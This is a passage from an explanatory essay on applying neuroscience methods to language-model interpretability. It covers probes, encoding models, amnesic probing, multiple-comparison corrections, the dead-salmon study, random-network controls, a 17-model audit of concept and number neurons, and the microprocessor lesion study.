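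Researchers could compare the two dissimilarity matrices without matching voxels to units. *Representational geometry* explains that such a mapping is hard to establish and generally requires a separate experiment, whereas the two matrices always list the same pairs of stimuli. Comparing matrices also avoids part of the rotation problem. If researchers measure dissimilarity as ordinary distance, rotating a network's residual stream leaves the matrix unchanged, although it would change which units a localizer selects.

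RSA doesn't show which units matter, and a few units with very large activations can dominate the result. It can also disagree with other measures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews work on whether better image classifiers are more brain-like. On the Brain-Score benchmark they were, up to a point, but one study that used RSA found that more complex models matched brain activity less well.

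### Predicting brain responses from a model

Encoding models work in the opposite direction from probes. Researchers give a language model the text a person read or heard in the scanner, then predict each voxel's signal from the model's activations.

The scanner records one image in the time it takes to read several words, so the units' activations must first be matched to its timing. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, averaged each unit's activations over the tokens that fell within one image. They then delayed and smoothed the averages to imitate the slow blood response.

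For each voxel, the researchers choose a list of weights $w$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - w \cdot x_t\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the voxel's signal in image $t$, $x_t$ is the list of activations, and $w \cdot x_t$ is the prediction. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. The penalty matters because the data are scarce. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) uses one dataset in which people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words per second, which produced 1,211 images per person. With a quarter of the images set aside for testing, about 900 remain to fit a weight for each of BERT's 768 activations, and without a penalty the weights would mostly fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual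 signals in the test images.

How researchers choose those images can decide the result. The blood response is slow, so consecutive images are nearly the same. A commentary in *Open reviews* (2025) explains that if researchers assign images to training and testing at random, most test images will have a close neighbour in the training set. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that this mistake had contributed to influential but spurious results. On the datasets they examined, simple signals such as word rate and position in the text predicted brain responses about as well as trained language models. The researchers note that many studies avoid these problems.

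Even in a careful study, a model can fit brain responses well without sharing the brain's mechanism. If a voxel responds more to unpredictable sentences, any model whose activations contain information about predictability can predict its response, however the model arrives at that information. *Linguistics and human brain* gives the example of predicting the brain's response to grammar from superficial word statistics. AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison is another reason for caution, because random units predicted brain responses about as well as language units once the sets were large enough.

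The fit between models and brains is not entirely an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the fit remains when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, and appears only for models trained on human language. This is good evidence that models and brains carry some of the same information about language, but not that they process it in the same way.

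### Making a model less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva tested whether a model needs the information that predicts brain activity. They continued training BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict words well while producing activations from which brain responses are hard to predict. Control models had the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real link between activations and brain responses to remove.

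The less brain-like models did worse overall on more than 200 language tests. The effect was weaker in GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence.

That conclusion is too strong. The tests were probes, so they measured how much linguistic information a classifier could read from the activations, not how well the models used language. Merlin and Toneva also compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well. The less brain-like models had therefore lost linguistic information without getting noticeably worse at word prediction, the only language task they were trained on.

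### Which features predict the brain?

An encoding model with thousands of weights per voxel is hard to interpret. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They also added the sentence's average surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under the model. The brain data came from eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times.

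In the voxels Lepori and colleagues used to validate the method, an average of 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the full residual stream. For voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as anything else. In the language network, the encoding models relied most on the 128 most general features, only 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues caution that this could simply reflect how coarse voxels are.

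They also found voxels that responded to content about people, such as relationships and emotions. In the five participants with enough of these voxels to analyse, 143 of 178 (80%) lay in an area linked to Theory of Mind, although the researchers had ignored location when selecting them. Of the other well-predicted voxels, 23% did. Running a Theory of Mind localizer on the same people would be a stronger test.

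Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse features by the tasks that activate them. They call the 270 groups "parcels", after the regions in a brain atlas. When they used the parcels to predict responses to spoken stories in ten language-related brain areas, the average correlation was 0.407, compared with 0.367 and 0.361 for two kinds of ordinary language-model features and 0.123 for word rate alone.

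Squaring the correlations suggests that the parcels explain roughly 17% of the variation and the better of the ordinary sets roughly 13%. The gain is modest, and part of it could come from having only 270 weights to fit. A comparison with 270 randomly formed groups would help to show how much comes from the parcels themselves.

The same study reports an RSA correlation of 0.774 for one brain network, the frontoparietal control network in the right hemisphere. This analysis compared descriptions of what the parcels and brain areas do, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a match between their patterns of activity would be.

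### Information that nothing uses

The main objection to all these methods is that information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. Neuroscientists call an extreme case "decoding from the retina". The signals from the eye must contain, in some form, the information a person needs to recognise things by sight, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina alone, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

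Researchers often allow only linear decoders, reasoning that a later neuron or unit could easily compute the same kind of weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues think this is a reasonable approximation, but note that most steps between layers in a language model are nonlinear. The network also may not use a property that is easy to decode. They cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a property into a random half of a network's inputs, and decoders could recover it even though it was irrelevant to the task.

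### Control tasks

Another problem with a probe's accuracy is that the probe is trained too and may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang examined this by training probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is different from the selectivity of a unit.

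| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was hardly better at parts of speech but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control task can also change how ELMo's layers compare. The linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between this accuracy and its accuracy on the control task was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Part of the first layer's advantage may come from how easily individual words can be identified there.

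*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. The network's activations also contribute, because they contain the identity of each word. Its own probing method scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat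 their controls. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Amnesic probing

Control tasks help show that information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the network uses the information by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations, and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

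A probe on BERT's last layer was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Removing this information from the layer barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word to be predicted. When the researchers hid that word, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by less than a point. BERT's last layer therefore contains information about phrase boundaries that has almost no effect on its predictions. Removing the coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%.

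Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property mattered. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase boundaries alone are a clear example of the mismatch.

The size of the damage is less trustworthy, because the method deletes so much. To remove grammatical relations, such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods. One of these, mean projection, deletes one direction per label, which is the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each deletion, compared with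 94.1% before.

| Property removed | Repeated probes | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |

With the original method, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting two of the three properties, so those results aren't evidence about the properties themselves. With mean projection, deleting any of the three properties did more damage than deleting random directions. BERT seems to use this information, but its accuracy depends on it much less than the original figures suggested.

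Deleting too little can be just as misleading. Many researchers remove only the direction their probe found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a network stores the same value $y$ in two units, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that unit leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. Performance then collapses if later layers use the first unit, even though $y$ is still there, and stays the same if they use the second, even though $y$ may be essential.

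In Jiang's experiments, newly trained probes almost always recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even. On this task, deleting any single probe direction from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 points on average. Deleting 256 directions found by repeated probing removed 71% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 2% for 256 random directions. Random directions are an imperfect control even here, because the directions that probes find may also carry other information the model needs.

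### Choosing a probe for the question

Ivanova and colleagues conclude from the debate in neuroscience that no single probe is best, because researchers use probes to answer different questions. Researchers can use as powerful a decoder as they like to test whether information is present at all, but to test whether later layers could easily use it, they need a decoder limited to the computations those layers can do. An encoding model is better for comparing two accounts of what a layer represents, such as the sounds of words and their grammar, because both may be equally easy to decode even when one explains far more of the layer's activity.

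Probes can also guide an ablation, but Ivanova and colleagues warn that even a successful ablation doesn't show where the network processes the information. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network that only uses it several layers later. Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where an ablation will have the most effect. In Jiang's experiments with a pretrained Mamba model, a type of recurrent network, a probe for bracket nesting depth was most accurate in the last layer, at 99%. Deleting the probe's direction there lowered the model's score by less than one point, while deleting the corresponding direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46.

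## How can these methods find a specialised unit where there is none?

BERT's last layer contains phrase information, though the model barely uses it. Researchers who run enough tests can also get a positive result from a system that doesn't contain what they are looking for. The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. They asked the fish to work out what emotion each person was feeling. They showed the photographs in ten-second blocks, each followed by twelve seconds of rest. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest, as they would for a living person.

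A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions don't really differ. One group in the salmon's brain cavity met both criteria, and so did a smaller one in its spinal column.

A scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of 0.001 about 130 will pass on average even if none of them responds to anything. Requiring a group of voxels to pass together gives limited protection, because false positives tend to come in clumps. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because researchers smooth the images. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum group of ten voxels found "active" regions in pure noise almost every time.

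After correction for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even with a permitted error rate of 25% instead of 5%. The major software packages already offered such corrections, but of 260 studies of this type in *NeuroImage* in 2008, only 193 (74%) used them.

### The same arithmetic in a language model

The language localizer tested 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B. If no unit responded differently to sentences and nonwords, about 6,554 would still pass a threshold of 0.05 on average. If the tests were independent, the number would nearly always be within 200 of that. But an entry of the residual stream often has similar values after neighbouring blocks, so false positives come in groups here too, and the number could vary much more.

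The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{131{,}072} \approx 0.0000004$$

This keeps the probability of even one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. However, it misses real preferences that are weak. With the localizer's 240 items per condition, a unit would need a t-value of about 5.1, or a d-prime of about 0.47, to pass.

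A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the usual procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at position $k$ with its own limit:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that meets its limit, and accept that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and five values above 0.2. Without correction, five results pass at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005, so only one passes. The first five Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first three results pass.

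Some researchers who study AI models now routinely correct for multiple tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which examines models trained on data from individual cells, corrects across 153 tests and reports the p-values before and after correction. One p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.011 and stayed significant, while another rose from 0.068 to 0.124.

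The language localizer selects the top 1% of units instead of using p-values, so it would select 1,310 units even in a model with no preference for sentences. Their t-values would run from about 2.3 to about 4.4, so all of them would pass an uncorrected test at 0.05, but usually none would pass the Bonferroni threshold. Bennett and colleagues accept a lenient threshold for defining a brain region only if researchers then test the region on independent data, and a top-1% list needs the same check.

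### Circular analysis

Correcting for multiple tests limits how many units researchers wrongly select as specialised, but the selected units' preferences will still appear too large if researchers measure them on the data they used for selection. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this reuse of data double dipping.

A simulation published by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how noise can look like specialisation. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. The researchers select voxels by how much more strongly they respond to A than to D, which favours voxels where noise raised the response to A. In the same data, those voxels seem to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. The false difference disappears when the researchers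 select voxels using independent data.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this error in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in a year, according to Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*.

Artificial networks have no recording noise, but a small sample of inputs can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher records how 100,000 units respond to five sentences about Paris and five about other things, and none of the units has anything to do with Paris. If the activations follow bell curves and the units are independent, the best unit will typically have a d-prime of about 6, which makes it look like an extraordinarily selective Paris neuron. On new sentences, its d-prime will be around zero.

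Sorting units into groups can be circular as well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who divide neurons by their firing rates before a treatment, then find that rates rose in the low group and fell in the high group after it. Some neurons were in the low group only because their rates happened to be low at the time, so those rates would have risen without the treatment. The same would happen to units grouped by their activations on ten sentences and measured again on ten others.

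Researchers can also make this mistake with whole models. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same ablation scores to group their models and to test the groups.

### Reverse inference

Suppose a unit does respond to a certain ability or topic. Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for concluding, from the unit's activity, that the model is using that ability or processing that topic. Poldrack argues in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that such a conclusion doesn't follow logically from the activity, but that the activity can still be some evidence for it.

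How much evidence depends on what else activates the region. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* expresses this with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process}) \times P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active})}$$

Suppose half of a set of tasks involve language, and a region is active in 80% of those tasks and 60% of the others. When the region is active, the probability that the task involves language rises only from 50% to 57%. If the region were active in 10% of the other tasks, the probability would rise to 89%.

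Researchers made a well-known mistake of this kind with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain. *When fixing problems kills personal development* reports that early studies found this region active when possible responses conflict, and many papers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. Later studies showed that physical or mental effort activates it too, even without conflict.

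Suppose a unit in a language model activates on 90% of passages about songs and 1% of all other passages, so a researcher labels it a song unit. If only one passage in a thousand is about songs, just 8% of the passages that activate the unit will be about songs. The unit does distinguish songs from other passages, but the label is wrong for most of the passages that activate it. Similarly, some Theory of Mind units seem to matter just as much for tracking objects, so their activity during a story doesn't show that the model is reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

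Anyone with access to a model can run it on millions of ordinary passages and count how often a unit is active, whereas Poldrack had to estimate how often a brain region is active from a database of published imaging studies.

### Number units in an untrained network

Correction and fresh data help rule out preferences that are only noise, but they don't show whether a real preference has anything to do with what the network learned. To check that, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained network.

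Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects develops units tuned to number, much like neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. They showed the network 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes. Of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) changed their response with the number of items but not with the style of picture. Each of these units responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it.

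Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same network random weights and repeated the analysis. 12.8% of the units qualified as number units, with similar tuning curves. When they used more pictures, the share of number units in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 pictures for each combination of number and style, and to zero with 80. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units resulted from too little data.

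The random network is strong evidence that training on objects didn't create the number units. The disappearing units are harder to interpret. To count as a number unit, a unit had to show a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) and no significant effect of style. If no unit responded to number and the test's assumptions held, at most about 376 units should have passed, so multiple testing alone doesn't explain the 3,601 that did. With more pictures, even a tiny effect of style becomes significant and disqualifies a unit. Some of the lost units may have been tuned to number but also responded slightly to the size or spacing of the dots.

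Units can meet the criterion, however. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to report the number of objects, 68% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

Other researchers treat the number tuning of untrained units as real. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of AlexNet and still found number tuning. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they suggest that newborn animals' sense of number may also need no learning. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up on the original network, also reports number units before training. But these units' preferred numbers were mostly at the two ends of the range, and their responses varied more than those of the trained network's units.

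Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which received no signal from the photographs, an untrained network filters and combines the pixels of every picture, and some of the results will depend on how many dots there are. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports units selective for particular objects in a randomly initialised AlexNet. Using an untrained network as a control shows how much of a result comes from the input and the network's design, so that only what the trained network adds has to be explained by training.

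### A random BERT that detects sentiment

Méloux and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They reduced these averages to principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several components were significantly related to sentiment at the 0.05 level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

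The correlations are false positives of the same kind as in the salmon study, and Méloux and colleagues expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them. The probe, however, uses information that comes from the input. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn to tell a sentence with "awful" in it from one with "wonderful".

They therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ networks with the same design and random weights, then calculates

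$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21. Hewitt and Liang's control task randomises the labels instead of the network.

Méloux and colleagues tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

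- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used a small Pythia model and randomised only its blocks, keeping the trained embeddings (the list of numbers the model starts from for each token). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random blocks this fell to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that.

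The test shows that doing better than a guess is a very low standard for claiming that a network computes something. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. The probes had about 900 training sentences for 768 activations, which probably made them noisy, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and is still present after a pass through random layers.

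### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues think there is a deeper problem than false positives. Even with unlimited data and every correction, several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. They illustrate this with a tiny network in which two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if at least one unit is 1.

A researcher who keeps only A and sets B to zero finds that the output is still always right, and concludes that A is the unit responsible. Another researcher who keeps only B reaches the opposite conclusion with equally good evidence. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, since each consists of one unit. To separate them, the researchers have to set the units to values that the input wouldn't produce:

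| Test | Whole network | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Both matter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation fits every row. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations, especially if a backup pathway works only in some contexts. Méloux and colleagues cite studies of small networks, including random ones, in which exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

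Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they want to explain and which explanations they considered, and report every one that fits. They accept that networks may implement one particular mechanism and that better methods may find it, but argue that a researcher who wants to identify that mechanism still needs evidence that rules out the others. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

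### An audit of 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested how well several reported parallels between brains and language models hold up under such controls in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The results for concept neurons are a clear case of circular analysis. In one representative model, the MLP neurons most selective for a concept had a d-prime of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, the score on new sentences was lower than the scores for arbitrary "pseudo-concepts". A d-prime of 2 is still a strong preference, enough to sort about 84% of sentences correctly if the activations follow bell curves. But holding one of these neurons at a fixed value made the model's text worse without bringing up the concept.

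Adding a direction spread over many units, a technique called steering, worked better. To make a "Paris" direction, Wu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over sentences about Paris and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. When they added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B as it wrote a story about a woman looking out at her garden, the garden became a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower.

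Wu and colleagues found that steering worked at every model size, with no significant trend across five Qwen3 models, when they set the size of the added direction as a fraction of the residual stream's size. They chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on another. Steering had earlier seemed to work better in larger models, but in that test they had added the raw direction with the same multiplier everywhere. Its size ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's, depending on the model, so some models were steered more strongly than others.

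They call the original trend an artefact but can't rule out a real one. Their best estimate still has the effect growing by 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

### How the selection rule shapes number neurons

For number, Wu and colleagues gave the models the text "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, and recorded the MLP neurons. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated with the number on held-out data, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.98.

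In monkeys, many number neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves that peak at a preferred number. Wu and colleagues ranked the models' neurons by how well a straight line fitted their responses, and found no such neurons near the top, only ones whose activation kept rising or falling. This ranking could not have put bell-shaped neurons near the top, however precisely they were tuned. A neuron that peaks at 20, for example, rises over the first half of the range and falls over the second, so a straight line fits it badly.

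They then ranked the neurons by how well a curve that can bend fit their responses. Neurons with bell-shaped responses now appeared in every model. They made up 13% to 43% of the top 30 neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% in the Qwen models. Someone who had used only the first ranking would have reported a difference between brains and language models that was an artifact of the ranking.

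Some of these neurons could be responding to particular digits rather than to quantity. To check, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's tuning curve for numerals such as "17" with its curve for words such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. These neurons therefore seem to respond partly to quantity. The correlation was lower in most of the Qwen models.

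### Chinese and English neurons

The researchers looked for neurons that serve one language. They estimated each MLP neuron's importance on 32 Chinese sentences and their English translations by multiplying its activation by its gradient. They then set the most important neurons for one language to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted 12 other sentences in each language.

Removing Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. So Chinese seemed to have its own neurons in every model, and English usually did not.

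This asymmetry depended on how the neurons were ranked. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. With this ranking, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine models. They describe this as a reversal, although by these counts the asymmetry disappears.

The combined result is more reliable than the separate ones. Suppose Chinese is more fragile, so that removing any important neurons harms it by 3 points more than English. This raises the Chinese effect by 3 and lowers the English one by 3, so their sum stays the same. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese effect was 8.8 and the English effect was −4.2, a sum of 4.6. The sum was significantly above zero in all 17 models, which is fairly good evidence that they have some language-specific neurons, even where the English test alone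 fails.

### The world map

Only one finding, a map of the world, looked the same in all 17 models. Probes used the activations for the names of 45 cities to predict the latitude and longitude of cities they hadn't been trained on. They explained 43% to 68% of the variation, but almost none when the labels were shuffled. Wu and colleagues argue that this result is robust because it involves no choice of neurons and no intervention.

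Shuffling the labels shows that the activations contain information about location, but not that the models' layers computed it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiment, the trained embeddings of a Pythia model explained about 45% of the variation before any block had processed them. The studies used different models and places, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But running the 17 models with random blocks would show how much of the map their layers add.

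### Which control catches which error

Most of these controls need no retraining, and several reuse activations that the researcher has already stored.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Correct p-values for the number of units tested | Counting chance results as specialised units |
| Repeat the selection with shuffled labels | Treating a top-1% list as a finding when any data would produce one |
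| Select units on one set of inputs and measure them on another | Preferences exaggerated by circular analysis |
| Count how often the unit is active on ordinary inputs | Reverse inference from a unit that many things activate |
| Run the whole analysis on networks with random weights | Crediting training with what the input or the design supplies |
| Randomise the blocks but keep the trained embeddings | Crediting the layers with what the embeddings already contain |
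| Rank the units by a second criterion | Tuning shapes or asymmetries created by the selection rule |
| Scale interventions to the size of the activations, and choose the layer and strength on separate items | Differences between models that come from unequal doses |
| Force each candidate unit to new values, separately | Mistaking one of several sufficient units for the only one |

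## Would these methods explain a system that is already understood?

Controls can expose particular errors, but they can't confirm that an explanation is correct, because nobody fully knows how a brain or a large language model works. To test the methods themselves, researchers can apply them to a machine that engineers designed and can explain transistor by transistor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console.

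### Lesions in a microprocessor

The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Another team had photographed it under a microscope, traced its connections and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games, so Jonas and Kording could record or alter any transistor. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three "behaviours" of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was ten seconds of the game starting up.

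Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. The circuit that does the addition consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A method that explains the chip should lead towards this description.

To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced it to stay on, then checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the game's first frame. Doing this to any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and doing it to any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped one or two games but not the rest. (The paper's separate counts, 200 for two games and 186 for one, add up to one too many.)

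The chip's transistors carry out general operations that any program can use, and Donkey Kong is in the program that the chip reads from memory. Disabling a transistor can still stop Donkey Kong and no other game. In an animal, a lesion that abolished one behaviour and spared two others would look like evidence of a specialised part, and the same reasoning would wrongly identify a "Donkey Kong transistor".

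Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from the third binary digit of a sum to the fourth, and forcing it on blocks the carry. If Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might fail too, so whether the transistor is labeled a "Donkey Kong transistor" depends on which games the researchers tried.

If disabling a second transistor stops only Space Invaders, the two transistors form a double dissociation. This shows that the two games need different general operations at start-up, but not that either transistor is specialised for a game.

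### Recordings from the same chip

Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. But none of the five whose curves appear in the paper has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because transistor activity and screen brightness both changed between stages of the game.

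The researchers also averaged the switching within areas of the chip, much as a voxel combines the signals of many cells. The averages had rhythms that differed from area to area, as brain signals do, but they were by-products of the computation. The researchers also used a statistical method to infer which areas influence which others. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

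In the most ambitious analysis, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and summarised their activity as six patterns over time. They chose six because that number gave the results easiest to interpret. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals they knew the chip uses. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. So the method found real variables, but someone without the list of signals might not have recognised them, and finding the clock signal doesn't explain how the chip adds numbers.

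### Was the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording blame part of the failure on their choice of behaviours. Starting a game involves many kinds of operation, so a lesion can stop it for many reasons. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because it is hard to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain.

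Jonas and Kording also didn't run anything like a functional localizer. A researcher could compare how often each transistor switches during a program that adds numbers and during an otherwise identical program that copies them. Lesioning the transistors that switch more during addition might then damage sums and spare copying. That would be a good start towards finding the adder, but the researcher would have to suspect in advance that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording agree that better theories would have been the most obvious help.

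A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects to the comparison. Engineers developed transistors, chips and games mostly separately, so that each would work regardless of how the others worked inside. By contrast, learning adjusts a brain gradually, and training adjusts a network's weights according to how well the whole network performs. The essay suggests that this difference is why units in brains and networks often correspond to things in the world, such as Jennifer Aniston, while transistors don't.

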